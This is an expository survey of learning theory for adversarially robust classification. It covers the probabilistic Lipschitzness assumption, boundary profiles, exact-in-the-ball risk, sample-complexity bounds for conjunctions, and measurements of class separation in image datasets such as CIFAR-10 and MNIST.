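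Finding the largest value of a polynomial on a ball is NP-hard in general, so a fast algorithm is unlikely to exist. Lange and colleagues avoid this search by adding a coordinate, a, that roughly represents distance to the boundary. Ideally, the extended function would equal 1 at (x, a) if x is in the region of label 1 after that region has grown by a, or shrunk by |a| if a is negative. For example, if points on the line have label 1 when x ≥ 0, the extended function would equal 1 when x + a ≥ 0. Its values at (x, r) and (x, −r) would then be the largest and smallest labels within distance r of x.

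The training data show which side of the boundary each point is on, but not how far away the boundary is. The learner therefore can't fit the extended function directly. Instead, it looks for a polynomial Q(x, a) that fits the labels at a = 0 and satisfies a self-consistency condition:

steepest slope of Q in x ≤ slope of Q in a.

Suppose this holds everywhere and the adversary moves x to some z at most r away. Consider the straight path from (x, −r) to (z, 0). Along it, a rises by r while x moves by at most r, so the rise in Q from changing a is at least as large as any fall from changing x. Hence Q(x, −r) ≤ Q(z, 0). A similar path from (x, r) gives the upper bound, and together

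Q(x, −r) ≤ Q(z, 0) ≤ Q(x, r).

Two evaluations of Q therefore bound its values over the whole ball. The learner minimises the average of |Q(x, 0) − y| while keeping the average of Q(x, r) − Q(x, −r) below a constant times K · r. This limit and the self-consistency condition are both convex constraints on the coefficients of Q, so standard optimisation methods can handle them efficiently.

The algorithm limits only the average squared violation of the slope condition, because the proof doesn't provide a low-degree polynomial that satisfies the condition everywhere. An adversary could look for the rare places with large violations, so the algorithm also smooths Q with Gaussian noise of size σ, of order ε/K. If the average violation was exponentially small in r²/σ², then after smoothing, the violation is small throughout the ball around x for all x outside a set of probability at most K · r/4.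 Making the average that small requires a degree of order r²/σ⁴, which produces the term K⁴r²/ε⁴ in the exponent.

The last step turns the polynomial into a classifier. If opt_K is zero, one random threshold is usually enough, because at least four fifths of thresholds keep both the error and the boundary volume within ten times their averages. But if opt_K is 10%, a factor of ten makes the error bound useless. In that case, the algorithm uses three thresholds and divides the space into parallel strips with at most 24 cuts. It assigns one threshold to each strip so that the overall error and boundary volume stay close to their averages. The cuts add a boundary volume of order r.

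The authors report that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed both the extra coordinate and the argument for dividing the space.

### How useful the bounds are

The constants are large. For K = 1, the terms in the proof add up to a boundary volume of more than 25r, of which the 24 cuts account for about 19r. At r = 0.05, where a halfspace through the origin has a boundary volume of 4%, the bound is above 100%, so it guarantees nothing. With ε = 0.05 as well, the running time is about d^400 before counting constants and logarithmic factors in the exponent. The theorem shows how the running time grows with dimension, but the algorithm is too slow to run at these settings.

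The problem is much easier when a halfspace labels every point correctly, because linear programming quickly finds one that fits all the examples. Any halfspace has a boundary volume of at most 0.8r, so the learner doesn't need a special algorithm for robustness.

Lange and colleagues compute K for several classes and compare the running time with known lower bounds for statistical-query algorithms. The table gives the exponent of d up to constants, and also up to logarithmic factors in the third column.

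| Class | Boundary profile K | Exponent for the robust learner, any r ≤ 1/K | Lower bound on the exponent, without robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| All classifiers with profile K | K | K²/ε⁴ | K²/ε² |
| Euclidean balls | constant | 1/ε⁴ | 1/ε² |
| Intersections of m halfspaces | √(log m) | (log m)/ε⁴ | (log m)/(log log m) + 1/ε² |
| Any combination of m halfspaces | m | m²/ε⁴ | m²/ε² |
| Convex sets | d^(1/4) | √d/ε⁴ | √d/(log d) + 1/ε² |

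The lower bounds apply to certain ranges of the parameters and account for both the number of queries and their precision. *Near-Optimal Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Agnostically Learning Intersections of Halfspaces* (Hsu, Sanford and colleagues, 2022) proves the one for intersections. In the first row, the robust learner's exponent improves to K²/ε² when K · r is at most about ε, which matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors. At such radii, requiring robustness makes it almost no harder computationally to compete with the most accurate classifier in the class. At larger radii, a gap remains between ε² in the lower bound and ε⁴ in the learner's exponent.

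The value of K matters as much as the linear form of the bound. Most of the lower bounds in the table allow arbitrary labels, so they don't apply directly when PL holds with deterministic labels. But Klivans, O'Donnell and Servedio proved that learning convex sets to a fixed accuracy can require 2^(c√d) examples, for some constant c > 0, even when a convex set labels every point correctly. K is at most of order d^(1/4) for these sets, so Gaussian inputs and a linear φ do not make learning feasible if K grows that fast.

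### Correcting a classifier after training

In 2025, Lange and Vasilyan solved the problem for halfspaces. Their algorithm produces a classifier whose ordinary error is within order ε of the best halfspace's and whose boundary volume is of order r + ε. It runs in time d raised to a power of about 1/ε². It also begins with polynomial regression, then corrects the result by checking random points around each x. If too many of them have a different label from x, it flips the label of x.

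This correction can fail for more complicated classifiers. Suppose the points with label 1 form a thin band between two parallel planes r/100 apart. Almost all the random points around a point in the band fall outside it, so the correction relabels the whole band and leaves a constant classifier. A band through the origin has probability about 0.004r, so mislabeling it causes too much error if ε is much smaller than that. The extra-coordinate method avoids this problem because a band has a boundary profile of at most 1.6.

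*Testable Sanitization via Boundary Geometry* (Zampetakis, Mamali and colleagues, 2026) starts with a classifier that someone else has trained. Its example is a bank that buys a loan-approval model and worries that applicants could exploit hidden weaknesses in it. The algorithm can query the model and draw samples from the data distribution. It must either reject the model or return a similar one with a small boundary volume, and it must not reject a model that meets the promised conditions.

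Their method makes no assumption about the data distribution, but it protects a smaller radius. According to Lange and colleagues, the radius shrinks by a factor of about √d (28 for images with 784 pixels), and this loss is unavoidable up to logarithmic factors. Under the guarantee, how far the new model may differ from the old one also depends on the boundary volume, and higher accuracy requires further assumptions.

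### What depends on the Gaussian assumption

Without any assumption on the inputs, a bounded boundary profile is not enough even to learn from a reasonable number of examples. Lange and colleagues show this using exponentially many well-separated points that can have any labels, similar to the earlier ten-dimensional grid.

Bubeck and colleagues' hard problem does not contradict the new theorem, because the problem's inputs aren't Gaussian. Along the hidden directions, the inputs cluster in short intervals, leaving gaps that a Gaussian would fill. But a learner that uses statistical queries can't efficiently distinguish this structure from Gaussian noise, so it may be unable to check whether the theorem's assumption holds.

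Lange and colleagues extend their theorem to isotropic, strongly log-concave distributions. A distribution is isotropic if its coordinates are uncorrelated and each has mean 0 and variance 1. Strongly log-concave means, roughly, that the density falls off at least as fast as some Gaussian in every direction. The exponent stays the same up to logarithmic factors and a constant that depends on the distribution. The extension relies on an approximation theorem that Bizeul and Klartag announced in September 2026.

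The extension does not cover uniform data on a cube, because the uniform distribution is log-concave but not strongly log-concave. The 2025 algorithm covers this case after rescaling, but only for halfspaces.

The Gaussian assumption also helps with noisy labels, for which φ does not bound Φ. Suppose the probability p(x) of label 1 is L-Lipschitz for some L ≥ 1, so φ(λ) = 0 for every λ up to 1/L. *Geometrically Constrained Learning II* (Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan, 2026) gives an algorithm for Gaussian inputs that outputs an L-Lipschitz function with squared error within ε of the best such function. It runs in time (d + 1)^poly(L/ε). Since p minimises squared error, the output's average squared distance from p is at most ε. An adversary can change the estimated probability by at most L · r at any point, but a small change near 1/2 can still flip the predicted label.

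## What if the true label can change inside the adversary's reach?

An adversary can turn a handwritten 3 into an 8 by adding a few strokes. Under the usual robust risk, every test point keeps its original label, so the classifier is wrong unless it still outputs 3. But a person would read the altered image as an 8, and we could require the classifier to do the same. Gourdeau's doctoral thesis, *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023), studies learning under this second standard and suggests PL as an assumption for it.

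Let c be the labelling function, which must now give a true label to every place the adversary can reach, including places where no data fall. The exact-in-the-ball risk of a classifier h is

R_E(h) = the probability, over a random point x, that some z within distance r of x has h(z) ≠ c(z).

The usual robust risk R(h) has c(x) in place of c(z).

The right choice depends on what the adversary changes. If a fraudster alters the scan of a cheque, the customer still owes the amount originally written, so the bank wants the original digit. If the software is meant to report what the image shows, the new digit is correct. Similarly, a seller who tampers with the softness gauge doesn't change the papaya's taste, but one who ripens the fruit may.

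Gourdeau advises choosing the risk according to the data. The usual risk suits classes with a wide margin between them, such as photographs of boats and dogs. The exact-in-the-ball risk suits problems with a lot of probability near the boundary, where the usual risk penalises a classifier for predicting the true label when that label changes.

The exact-in-the-ball risk is harder to measure because it requires the true labels of points outside the sample. To check a labelled example under the usual definition, a learner needs only that label and its own classifier. The exact-in-the-ball definition also assumes deterministic labels. Gourdeau leaves the noisy case open but mentions a candidate definition from Pang and colleagues, which compares the output at the perturbed input with the label probabilities there.

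### How far apart the two risks can be

Either the usual robust risk or the exact-in-the-ball risk can be larger. In the uniform papaya example with a true cut-off at 0.5 and r = 0.02, the true cut-off has a usual robust risk of 0.04 and an exact-in-the-ball risk of zero. A learner with its cut-off at 0.53 has a usual robust risk of 0.05. It disagrees with the truth between 0.50 and 0.53, and the adversary can move any papaya between 0.48 and 0.55 into that range, so its exact-in-the-ball risk is 0.07.

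The gap between the two has a simple limit. Let the margin mass M(r) be the probability that the true label changes somewhere within r of a random point. If x is outside this margin, every reachable z has the same true label as x, so "h(z) differs from c(z)" and "h(z) differs from c(x)" mean the same thing. The two risks can therefore disagree only about points in the margin, and for every classifier h

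|R_E(h) − R(h)| ≤ M(r).

The true cut-off attains this bound, with a gap of exactly 0.04. The inequality follows from the definitions in a few steps and is not one of Gourdeau's theorems.

If the data fill the whole space, the labelling function is the canonical classifier and M(r) equals the margin rate Φ(r). If the data have gaps, M(r) can be much larger. Suppose every papaya has softness 0.4 and is not tasty, while the true cut-off is 0.41. The data contain only one label, so φ and Φ are zero at every distance. But an adversary with reach 0.02 can push every papaya past the true cut-off, so M(0.02) = 1. The 2013 version of PL can't rule this case out, but the 2011 formula can if we apply it to the whole space.

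When M(r) is small, a learner designed for the usual risk also does well under the new one. If the class contains c, we can put M(r) in place of Φ(r) in the earlier bound based on the theorem of Hanneke and Shaeiri, and add another M(r) for the change of definition. With D = d + log(1/δ) as before, this gives

R_E(h) ≤ 2M(r) + C · ( √( M(r) · D / m ) + D / m ).

With a margin mass of 4%, this is 8% plus an excess that shrinks as the number of examples m grows.

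But more data may not reduce the risk below M(r). On the uniform papayas, a learner whose cut-off is off by 0.0001 disagrees with the truth only on an interval of that length, but the adversary can reach the interval from up to 0.02 away on either side, so the exact-in-the-ball risk is 0.0401. The risk falls to zero only if the learner finds the cut-off exactly, which it can't do from a finite sample.

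Gourdeau avoids this difficulty for continuous inputs by limiting the adversary's precision. A point z counts as a counterexample only if the classifier is wrong throughout a small ball of radius τ around z. A papaya cut-off within 2τ of the true one therefore has no counterexamples.

### One flipped bit can be enough

Most theory about this risk concerns strings of n bits. Distance is the number of bits in which two strings differ, so the adversary may flip up to r bits.

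*On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2021) proves that without an assumption on the distribution, almost no class is learnable in this sense, even when r = 1. The only exceptions are classes with a single function, or with two functions that disagree on every input, so that a single example identifies the correct function.

A simplified version of the proof starts with two functions in the class that agree on one input and disagree on another. If we turn the first input into the second by flipping one bit at a time, at some step we must go from an input z where the functions agree to a neighbour z′ where they disagree. Suppose every data point is z, so that both functions fit any sample. The adversary can move z to z′, and any label the classifier predicts there is wrong for one of the two functions. If the true function is equally likely to be either,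 the expected risk is at least 1/2, no matter how many examples the learner has.

In the published proof, every string has positive probability, but each bit that matters differs from z so rarely that a sample of polynomial size is likely to miss the difference.

In a more natural example, the first two bits are always equal in the data, and the label is either the first bit or the second. An ordinary learner can copy either bit and never err. When the adversary flips one of them, the two rules disagree, and the learner cannot tell from the data which rule is correct.

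The usual robust risk has no such obstacle. If every data point is z, a classifier that assigns z's label everywhere has zero usual risk. Hanneke and Shaeiri's learner can treat each training example's label as correct throughout its ball because the usual definition requires that label there. Under the definition considered here, the same step could train the learner on false labels, since the true label can change inside the ball.

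### Conjunctions need exponentially many examples

Simple rules can be hard to learn even on the uniform distribution, where every string is equally likely. A monotone conjunction labels an input 1 if every bit in some fixed set is 1. For example, if the bits record whether a papaya is soft, yellow or fragrant, then "tasty if soft and yellow" is a monotone conjunction. Ordinary learning of monotone conjunctions takes on the order of n examples.

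The 2021 paper showed that no polynomial number of examples is enough once r grows faster than log n. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robustly Learning Decision Lists against Evasion Attacks* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2022) showed that, for any κ below 2 and large enough n, a learner needs at least 2^(κr) examples.

The proof uses two conjunctions of exactly 2r variables each, with no variables in common. A random input satisfies a given conjunction with probability 2^(−2r), so a sample much smaller than 2^(2r) probably contains only inputs labelled 0, whichever conjunction is the true one. For r = 10, 2^(−2r) is about one in a million, and the chance that none of 360,000 random inputs satisfies either conjunction is above one half.

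But the adversary can often make a conjunction true. A random input has at least r ones among the 2r relevant bits with probability above one half, and the adversary can then flip the remaining zeros. The resulting input satisfies one conjunction but usually not the other. The exact-in-the-ball risk of one conjunction measured against the other is therefore close to 1/2 or higher, so a classifier trained on a sample whose labels are all zero can't have low risk against both. Gourdeau and colleagues conclude that the expected risk is at least 5/48 for one of the two targets.

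Under the usual definition of robust risk, this problem is trivial. When r = 10, a classifier that always answers 0 has a risk of one in a million by that definition, because the adversary can't change its answer, but the classifier's exact-in-the-ball risk is 59%.

*When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2022) shows that even if the learner can ask for more labels near its training points, the total number of examples and queries must still be exponential in r for general conjunctions, which may also require some bits to be 0. A set of 2r variables gives 2^(2r) such conjunctions, each true on a different pattern of those bits, so an answer of 0 rules out only one of them. Gourdeau's thesis leaves open whether the same holds for monotone conjunctions.

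A stronger kind of query does help. The learner submits a classifier and a training point, and finds out whether the classifier is right everywhere within some distance of that point. If it is not, the learner receives a counterexample. Many classes become learnable under every distribution when this distance equals r, but learning is again impossible for a wide variety of classes when it is even slightly smaller. This is because two candidates may differ only at points that are within the adversary's reach but too far away for the queries to check.

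### Log-Lipschitz distributions

Another approach is to restrict the data instead of helping the learner. A distribution on bit strings is α-log-Lipschitz if flipping any one bit changes an input's probability by at most a factor of α. *Learning using Local Membership Queries* (Awasthi, Feldman and Kanade, 2012) introduced these distributions to study a different kind of learning. The uniform distribution has α = 1. Bits may depend on each other to some extent, as height and weight do, but no bit can be an exact copy of another, which excludes the earlier example with two equal bits. Gourdeau argues that this exclusion is reasonable because an input in which two copies of the same feature disagree may not represent anything meaningful.

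The definition implies that every string has positive probability and that each bit takes each of its two values with probability at least η = 1/(1 + α), whatever the other bits are.

Under such distributions, monotone conjunctions are learnable from a polynomial number of examples as long as r is of order log n. The learner is the standard one, which starts with the conjunction of all n variables and removes any variable that is 0 in an example labelled 1. It never removes a variable in the target. The proof treats short and long targets separately.

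If the target has ℓ variables, each example has probability at least η^(ℓ+1) of justifying the removal of a given irrelevant variable. About log(n/δ)/η^(ℓ+1) examples are therefore enough to identify the target exactly with probability at least 1 − δ. This number is polynomial in n if ℓ is of order log n.

If the target is longer, the learner may keep some irrelevant variables, but these rarely cause an error. The learned conjunction contains every variable of the target, so the two can disagree only on inputs where the target is true. A random input has at least ηℓ zeros on average among the ℓ relevant bits, and the adversary would have to flip all of them to reach such an input. A concentration inequality that allows dependent bits shows that the adversary is very unlikely to be able to do this when r is at most ηℓ/2 and ℓ is large enough.

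Together with the lower bound, this makes log n the threshold for efficient learning of monotone conjunctions. The sample size in the published proof is still impractically large, at more than 10^45 for 1,000 uniform bits, r = 10 and ε = δ = 0.01. A direct count for the uniform distribution gives a much smaller number. A target of 35 or more variables is already safe on 99% of inputs, so the learner needs to identify only targets of up to 34 variables, for which about 400 billion examples are enough.

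The decision-list paper of 2022 extends the result to k-decision lists for every fixed k, which are chains of if-then-else rules in which each test looks at no more than k bits. The proof uses logical formulas to describe the inputs on which the learner and the truth disagree. It then shows that if few enough inputs satisfy such a formula, few inputs are within log n bit flips of satisfying it. An ordinary learner is therefore also robust if it is run to a much smaller error. Up to constants, the number of examples grows as 1/ε raised to the power 8^k · (1 + α)^(2k²). For k = 2 and uniform data, the exponent is 16,384.

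Log-Lipschitzness is a condition on the inputs alone, and it doesn't imply PL. For example, a parity labels an input by whether the number of ones in a fixed set of bits is odd. Flipping any bit in the set changes the label, so every input is one flip from the boundary, and PL fails as badly as possible. The true parity has a usual robust risk of 1, which is worse than a constant classifier's. But two different parities disagree on at least a fraction η of the data, so a learner that outputs a parity with ordinary error below η has found the true parity, and its exact-in-the-ball risk is zero for every r.

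### Does PL exclude the hard conjunctions?

The hard targets have 2r variables. Any input with at least r ones among those variables is within r flips of satisfying the conjunction, and by symmetry more than half of all inputs have at least r ones there. For r = 10, the fraction is 59%. (Distances between bit strings are whole numbers, so "within r" includes neighbours exactly r flips away.) The uniform distribution gives every point of the cube positive probability, so M(r), Φ(r) and φ(r) all equal this fraction. Requiring φ(r) to be at most 1/2, or any smaller number, therefore excludes the pair of conjunctions in the proof.

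It does not exclude slightly longer conjunctions. Suppose we require only that φ(10) be at most 5%, and take two conjunctions of 30 variables each that share no variables. Flipping ten bits can make a given conjunction true only if at least 20 of its 30 bits are already 1, which has probability 4.9%, so both conjunctions meet the requirement. Each is true on only about one input in a billion, so after 370 million examples there is still an even chance that every label is 0 under both.

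In that case the learner can't tell which conjunction is the target. The adversary can make exactly one of them true on about 9.6% of inputs, so the learner's risk, averaged over the two targets, is at least 4.8%. Always answering 0 has a risk of 4.9% and requires no data. So PL at the single distance r keeps the risk low, but reducing it well below φ(r) can take a number of examples exponential in r. This calculation adapts the published proof but doesn't appear in it.

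Bounding φ at every distance is a much stronger condition. Suppose φ(λ) ≤ 0.005 · λ for every λ, which again allows 5% at ten flips. For a conjunction of ℓ variables, every input is within ℓ flips of a different label, so φ(ℓ) = 1 and ℓ must be at least 200. Then ten flips can change the label only if at least 190 of the relevant bits are 1, which has probability below 10^(−40), so always answering 0 is almost perfect.

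Such a linear bound is a strong requirement on the cube. Gourdeau and colleagues cite a result by Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody that, under the uniform distribution, an adversary who flips on the order of √n bits can raise the probability of a mistake from 1% to 50%. If we apply the same geometry to a label that covers 1% of inputs, at least 49% of inputs lie within that many flips of the boundary. A bound φ(λ) ≤ Kλ can therefore hold only if K is at least of order 1/√n.

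### Gourdeau's proposal

In the thesis's final chapter, Gourdeau suggests studying labelling functions that satisfy PL, perhaps on log-Lipschitz distributions. The positive results so far hold for any pairing of a function in the class with a distribution in the family, so they can't benefit from a match between the labels and the data. PL would require such a match, and Gourdeau hopes that this would reduce the number of examples needed. Another reason to study PL is that it can keep the two risks different. A hard margin of more than r would make them equal, so the exact-in-the-ball version would be unnecessary. Under PL, the probability can decrease gradually toward the boundary, so enough can remain near it to justify the stricter definition.

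The log-Lipschitz assumption also complements PL, which by itself does not restrict labels where there is no data. That is why the papayas of softness 0.4 could satisfy PL and still make robust learning hopeless. On a log-Lipschitz distribution every string has positive probability, so φ counts every differently labelled place that the adversary can reach, and M(r) equals φ(r). The earlier bound then limits the exact-in-the-ball risk to 2φ(r) plus the excess, for any class of finite VC dimension that contains the labelling function.

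That is only part of what Gourdeau had in mind, because the positive results for log-Lipschitz distributions achieve arbitrarily small risk ε. The two conjunctions of 30 variables satisfy PL at the adversary's radius under the uniform distribution, which is as log-Lipschitz as possible. A theorem that achieves arbitrarily small risk with polynomially many examples, for r growing faster than log n, would therefore have to use more about φ than its value at r.

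No published theorem seems to carry out the proposal. The dblp publication list *Pascale Gourdeau*, updated in November 2025, shows no later title on PL. Gourdeau has since written two papers with Urner and Tosca Lechner, but they are about computability. The first, *On the Computability of Robust PAC Learning* (Gourdeau, Lechner and Urner, 2024), shows that a class can be robustly learnable, and a computer program can learn it in the ordinary, non-robust sense, yet no program can learn it robustly.

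The nearest later result is the 2026 theorem of Lange and colleagues, which combines Gaussian inputs with a boundary profile K. A Gaussian density is smooth but not log-Lipschitz, because its logarithm falls ever more steeply away from the centre. The theorem bounds the usual robust risk, and the inequality between the two risks extends the guarantee to the exact-in-the-ball risk. If labels are deterministic and the labelling function has boundary profile K, its margin mass is at most K · r, so the learner's exact-in-the-ball risk is also at most a constant times K · r.

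## Does real data satisfy the assumption?

Nobody knows φ for real images, so researchers have measured distances between images with different labels, counted ambiguous images, and tested how robust trained networks can be. The distances alone suggest a hard margin several times wider than the largest perturbation an attacker is allowed, but much of that margin may come from having few images in a space of thousands of dimensions.

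### Distances between differently labelled images

Yang and colleagues examined four datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (photographed house numbers), CIFAR-10, and Restricted ImageNet (larger photographs in nine classes). For each training and test image, they searched the training set for the closest image with a different label. They measured distance as the largest difference in any pixel value between two images, on a scale from 0 to 1.

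| Dataset | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training | Usual attack radius r |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |

Separation at radius r requires distances of at least 2r, and all four datasets meet this requirement. For CIFAR-10, according to a post on the UCSD ML blog, some classifier could be perfectly accurate and robust on these images up to a radius of 0.105, more than three times the usual radius.

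SVHN and Restricted ImageNet pass only because Yang and colleagues removed a few images. One SVHN image appeared twice, labelled once as a 1 and once as a 5, and another was clearly mislabelled. Removing three of the 73,257 training images raised the smallest distance between differently labelled images from 0 to 0.094. PL is less sensitive to such errors, since three images are only 0.004% of the training set.

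Separated data always have a perfectly accurate and robust classifier, by the theorem described earlier. This classifier can also be smooth, because the distance-based function it is built from never changes faster than 1/r.

### Why trained networks fall short

Yang and colleagues then asked why networks don't achieve this in practice. They trained networks in several ways and attacked them with a standard ten-step method that follows the network's gradient. They also measured smoothness, as the fastest rate at which the output changes within the attack radius, averaged over test images. These are some of the CIFAR-10 results:

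| Training method | Test accuracy | Test accuracy under attack | Training accuracy under attack | Average rate of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 93.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 426 |
| Penalty on steep gradients | 80.7% | 21.3% | 25.3% | 29 |
| Adversarial training | 83.5% | 43.5% | 93.5% | 26 |
| TRADES, strongest setting | 84.5% | 48.6% | 91.2% | 13 |

TRADES penalises differences between a network's outputs on an image and on its perturbed copy. It produced the smoothest and most robust network in the table, but smoothness alone isn't enough for robustness. The gradient penalty produced a network almost as smooth as the adversarially trained one, but with half its robust accuracy.

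The larger problem is generalisation. The adversarially trained network classifies 93.5% of its training images correctly under attack, but only 43.5% of test images. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, raised the robust test accuracy of TRADES to 52.3% but did not help adversarial training. On MNIST at radius 0.1, where the task is easier, the best network reached 98.7% accuracy under attack.

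When Yang and colleagues also trained the networks on the test images, accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 rose to 99.99%, so the networks can represent a robust solution. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness comes from current training methods. A shortage of data would also explain the pattern, since Prach and Lampert's construction shows that even widely separated classes can require exponentially many examples.

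### Estimating φ from a sample

The same distances give an estimate of the whole function φ. For each sample point, find the nearest sample point with a different label. Then let

φ̂(λ) = the fraction of sample points for which this distance is less than λ.

The smallest distances in the first table mark where φ̂ rises above zero. For CIFAR-10, φ̂(λ) is zero for every λ up to 0.212.

If labels are deterministic and correct, this estimate is too low on average. The sample contains only some of the points in each class region, so the nearest differently labelled point in the sample is never closer than the nearest region with a different label. Adding examples can shorten this distance but cannot lengthen it.

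In one dimension the bias is small. With 1,000 papayas drawn uniformly on each side of the cut-off at 1/2, plus the one being tested, φ̂(0.01) averages 1.9%, while φ(0.01) is 2%.

Now each papaya has ten independent traits, each uniform on [0, 1], and taste still depends only on softness. If distance is the largest difference in any trait, φ(0.01) is still 2%. But even in a sample of a million papayas, the closest pair with different labels is typically about 0.05 apart, so φ̂(0.01) is almost certainly zero and the sample appears to have a hard margin, although the classes touch.

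If each papaya had 3,072 traits, as many as a CIFAR-10 image has pixel values, the closest differently labelled pair among 50,000 papayas would be about 0.92 apart. Real images are much less spread out than this, but the example shows that a large measured distance can mean little.

A sample contains random neighbours of each point, but φ depends on the worst neighbour. If a sample has no close, differently labelled pairs, that is good evidence that such pairs are rare. But they can be rare even when every point has a differently labelled neighbour within the adversary's reach, as in the thousand copies of the two-point example.

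An experiment in the appendix of Yang and colleagues' paper suggests that this matters for real images. When they replaced the labels with random ones, the smallest distance between differently labelled training images fell from 0.212 to 0.125 for CIFAR-10 and from 0.737 to 0.231 for MNIST. They reasonably take the drop as evidence that the real classes are better separated than random ones.

But both datasets are still separated at the usual radius, which requires differently labelled images to be at least 0.062 apart for CIFAR-10 and 0.2 apart for MNIST. So some classifier is perfectly robust on the randomly labelled training images too, although no classifier can predict random labels on new images. Randomizing the labels only reduced the average distance to the nearest differently labelled image in CIFAR-10 from 0.479 to 0.476. Most of that distance comes from how sparsely the images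 fill the space, not from their labels.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements don't establish that the underlying distribution is separated. They argue that close images with different labels are at least rare enough not to appear in the test sets, so a classifier with high robust accuracy on those sets should be possible. Such a classifier does exist, but a learner has to find it without seeing the test labels.

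A larger sample would reduce the bias, and one can check for it by computing φ̂ on half the data and then on all of it. If the estimate rises, it has not converged. If it stays at zero, the sample may be too small to contain any close pairs. No sample can put a firm upper limit on φ without further assumptions, because a region with probability one in a billion could lie next to every image and make φ equal to 1.

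Such a region would barely affect the benchmark error B, but estimates of B from a sample are also too low on average. Averaged over samples, the best classifier for the whole distribution has a robust risk of B, and the classifier chosen to fit each sample does at least as well on it. Yang and colleagues note that optimal-transport estimates of the lowest robust error on standard datasets are zero at typical radii. These estimates must be zero whenever the sample itself is separated.

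### Ambiguous images and altered digits

Mislabelled images instead raise φ̂. If a fixed fraction of labels is wrong at random, a large enough sample will contain a wrongly labelled example near almost every point, and φ̂ will approach 1 at every distance. At current sample sizes, the effect is limited to a few odd pairs, like the duplicates in SVHN.

Ambiguous images cause a different difficulty, because an image can be far from all others in the dataset and still have no clear label. Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, studied this with CIFAR-10H, a dataset that records how several people labelled each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. They scored each image by

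1 − (share of people choosing the official label) + (largest share choosing any other label).

An image scores 0 if everyone agrees with its official label, 1 if another label is equally popular, and 2 if everyone agrees on a different label. More than 80% of the images score below 0.1, and about 2% score above 0.7. Networks make more of their mistakes on the uncertain images.

These images account for only a little of the robust error, though. When Zhang and Evans let one robust network abstain on the most uncertain 2% of images, its accuracy under attack rose from 59.5% on the full set to 60.4% on the remaining images. Even if the network had failed on every image it skipped, its accuracy would have risen only to 60.7%.

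A more serious objection is that a small change can turn an image of one class into an image of another. People saw some of the digits that Tramèr and colleagues altered by hand as a different digit, even though no pixel had changed by more than 0.3. If those altered images count as genuine digits, some differently labelled digits are at most 0.3 apart, less than half the 0.737 measured on MNIST.

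Arguably, nobody would write such digits, so they lie outside the data's support and PL ignores them. This answers the objection for the usual robust risk, which keeps the original label anyway, but not for the exact-in-the-ball risk, which requires the classifier to recognise the new digit. The objection is also weaker at the first table's radius of 0.1, because the experiment allowed changes at least three times as large.

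### The limit from concentration of measure

For some high-dimensional distributions, φ cannot be small at useful distances, however we choose the labels. Suppose inputs follow a standard Gaussian distribution in 3,072 dimensions and two classes are equally likely. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, among all sets of a given probability, a halfspace gains the least probability when expanded by a fixed Euclidean distance. A halfspace of probability 1/2, expanded by 2, has probability 97.7%, because a standard normal variable is below 2 with that probability. Each class, expanded by 2, therefore has probability at least 97.7%.

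Expanding either class by 2 therefore covers at least 97.7% of all inputs. At most 2.3% of inputs belong to class 0 and lie farther than 2 from class 1, and the same holds with the classes swapped. So at least 95% of inputs are within 2 of the other class, which means φ(2) ≥ 0.95. A typical input has length √3,072, or about 55, so the adversary needs to move it by less than 4% of its length to reach the other class.

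A sample would not show this. Two random inputs are typically about 78 apart, and the closest pair among 50,000 would be about 72 apart, so the measured separation would be at least 36 times the distance at which φ reaches 95%.

The same effect puts a lower bound on the exact-in-the-ball risk of any imperfect classifier. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2019) proved in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* that if the input distribution is concentrated in this way, an adversary can turn even a 1% error rate into near-certain failure with a small perturbation. In the Gaussian case, an error region with probability 1% grows to at least 50% when expanded by 2.33, and to 99% when expanded by 4.65.

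Images may avoid this problem because they vary much more in some directions than in others. A standard Gaussian input has a standard deviation of only 1 in every direction, although its length is 55. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, extended the inequality to Gaussians with unequal spread. For Euclidean distance, the extended inequality depends on the size of the perturbation divided by the largest standard deviation in any direction. If the largest standard deviation is 20, a flat boundary perpendicular to that direction leaves only 8% of inputs within a distance of 2 of the other class. Images could also form separate clusters, which a single Gaussian cannot describe.

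Concentration could still hold if images came from a smooth generator with Gaussian inputs. If the generator stretched distances by at most a factor of L and the two classes were equally likely, at least 95% of images would lie within 2L of the other class. But L may be large, and Prescott and colleagues caution that bounds from trained generators may not apply to real images.

Researchers test real datasets directly by looking for a set of images that grows slowly when expanded. Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, searched among regions built from boxes. On CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, they found one that grew from 5.9% of test images to 18.1%. Prescott and colleagues searched among halfspaces and found one that grew only from 5.2% to 6.3%. On MNIST at radius 0.3, their best halfspace grew from 1.25% to 1.75%, while the earlier method's region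 had grown from 1.15% to 7.2%.

These measurements do not share the bias of φ̂. The search uses one half of the data, and the researchers then count how many images in the other half fall in the set and how many fall in its expansion. The distance to a halfspace has an exact formula, so the counts do not depend on whether the sample contains a close neighbour.

Concentration therefore doesn't make the high robust error of current networks unavoidable. But the existence of a slowly growing set doesn't show that φ is small. The search doesn't use labels, and a classifier whose errors formed this set would be wrong throughout one halfspace and correct everywhere else, even near the true boundary between classes. Zhang and Evans point out that trained classifiers instead tend to make mistakes on ambiguous images.

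They repeated the search, also requiring the set to be about as ambiguous as the errors of real networks. For networks with at least 8% ordinary error on CIFAR-10, this lowered the estimated best robust accuracy from 90% to 82%. They describe this as an upper bound, but it comes from the best set their search found, so the true limit could be higher.

### The best current robust accuracy

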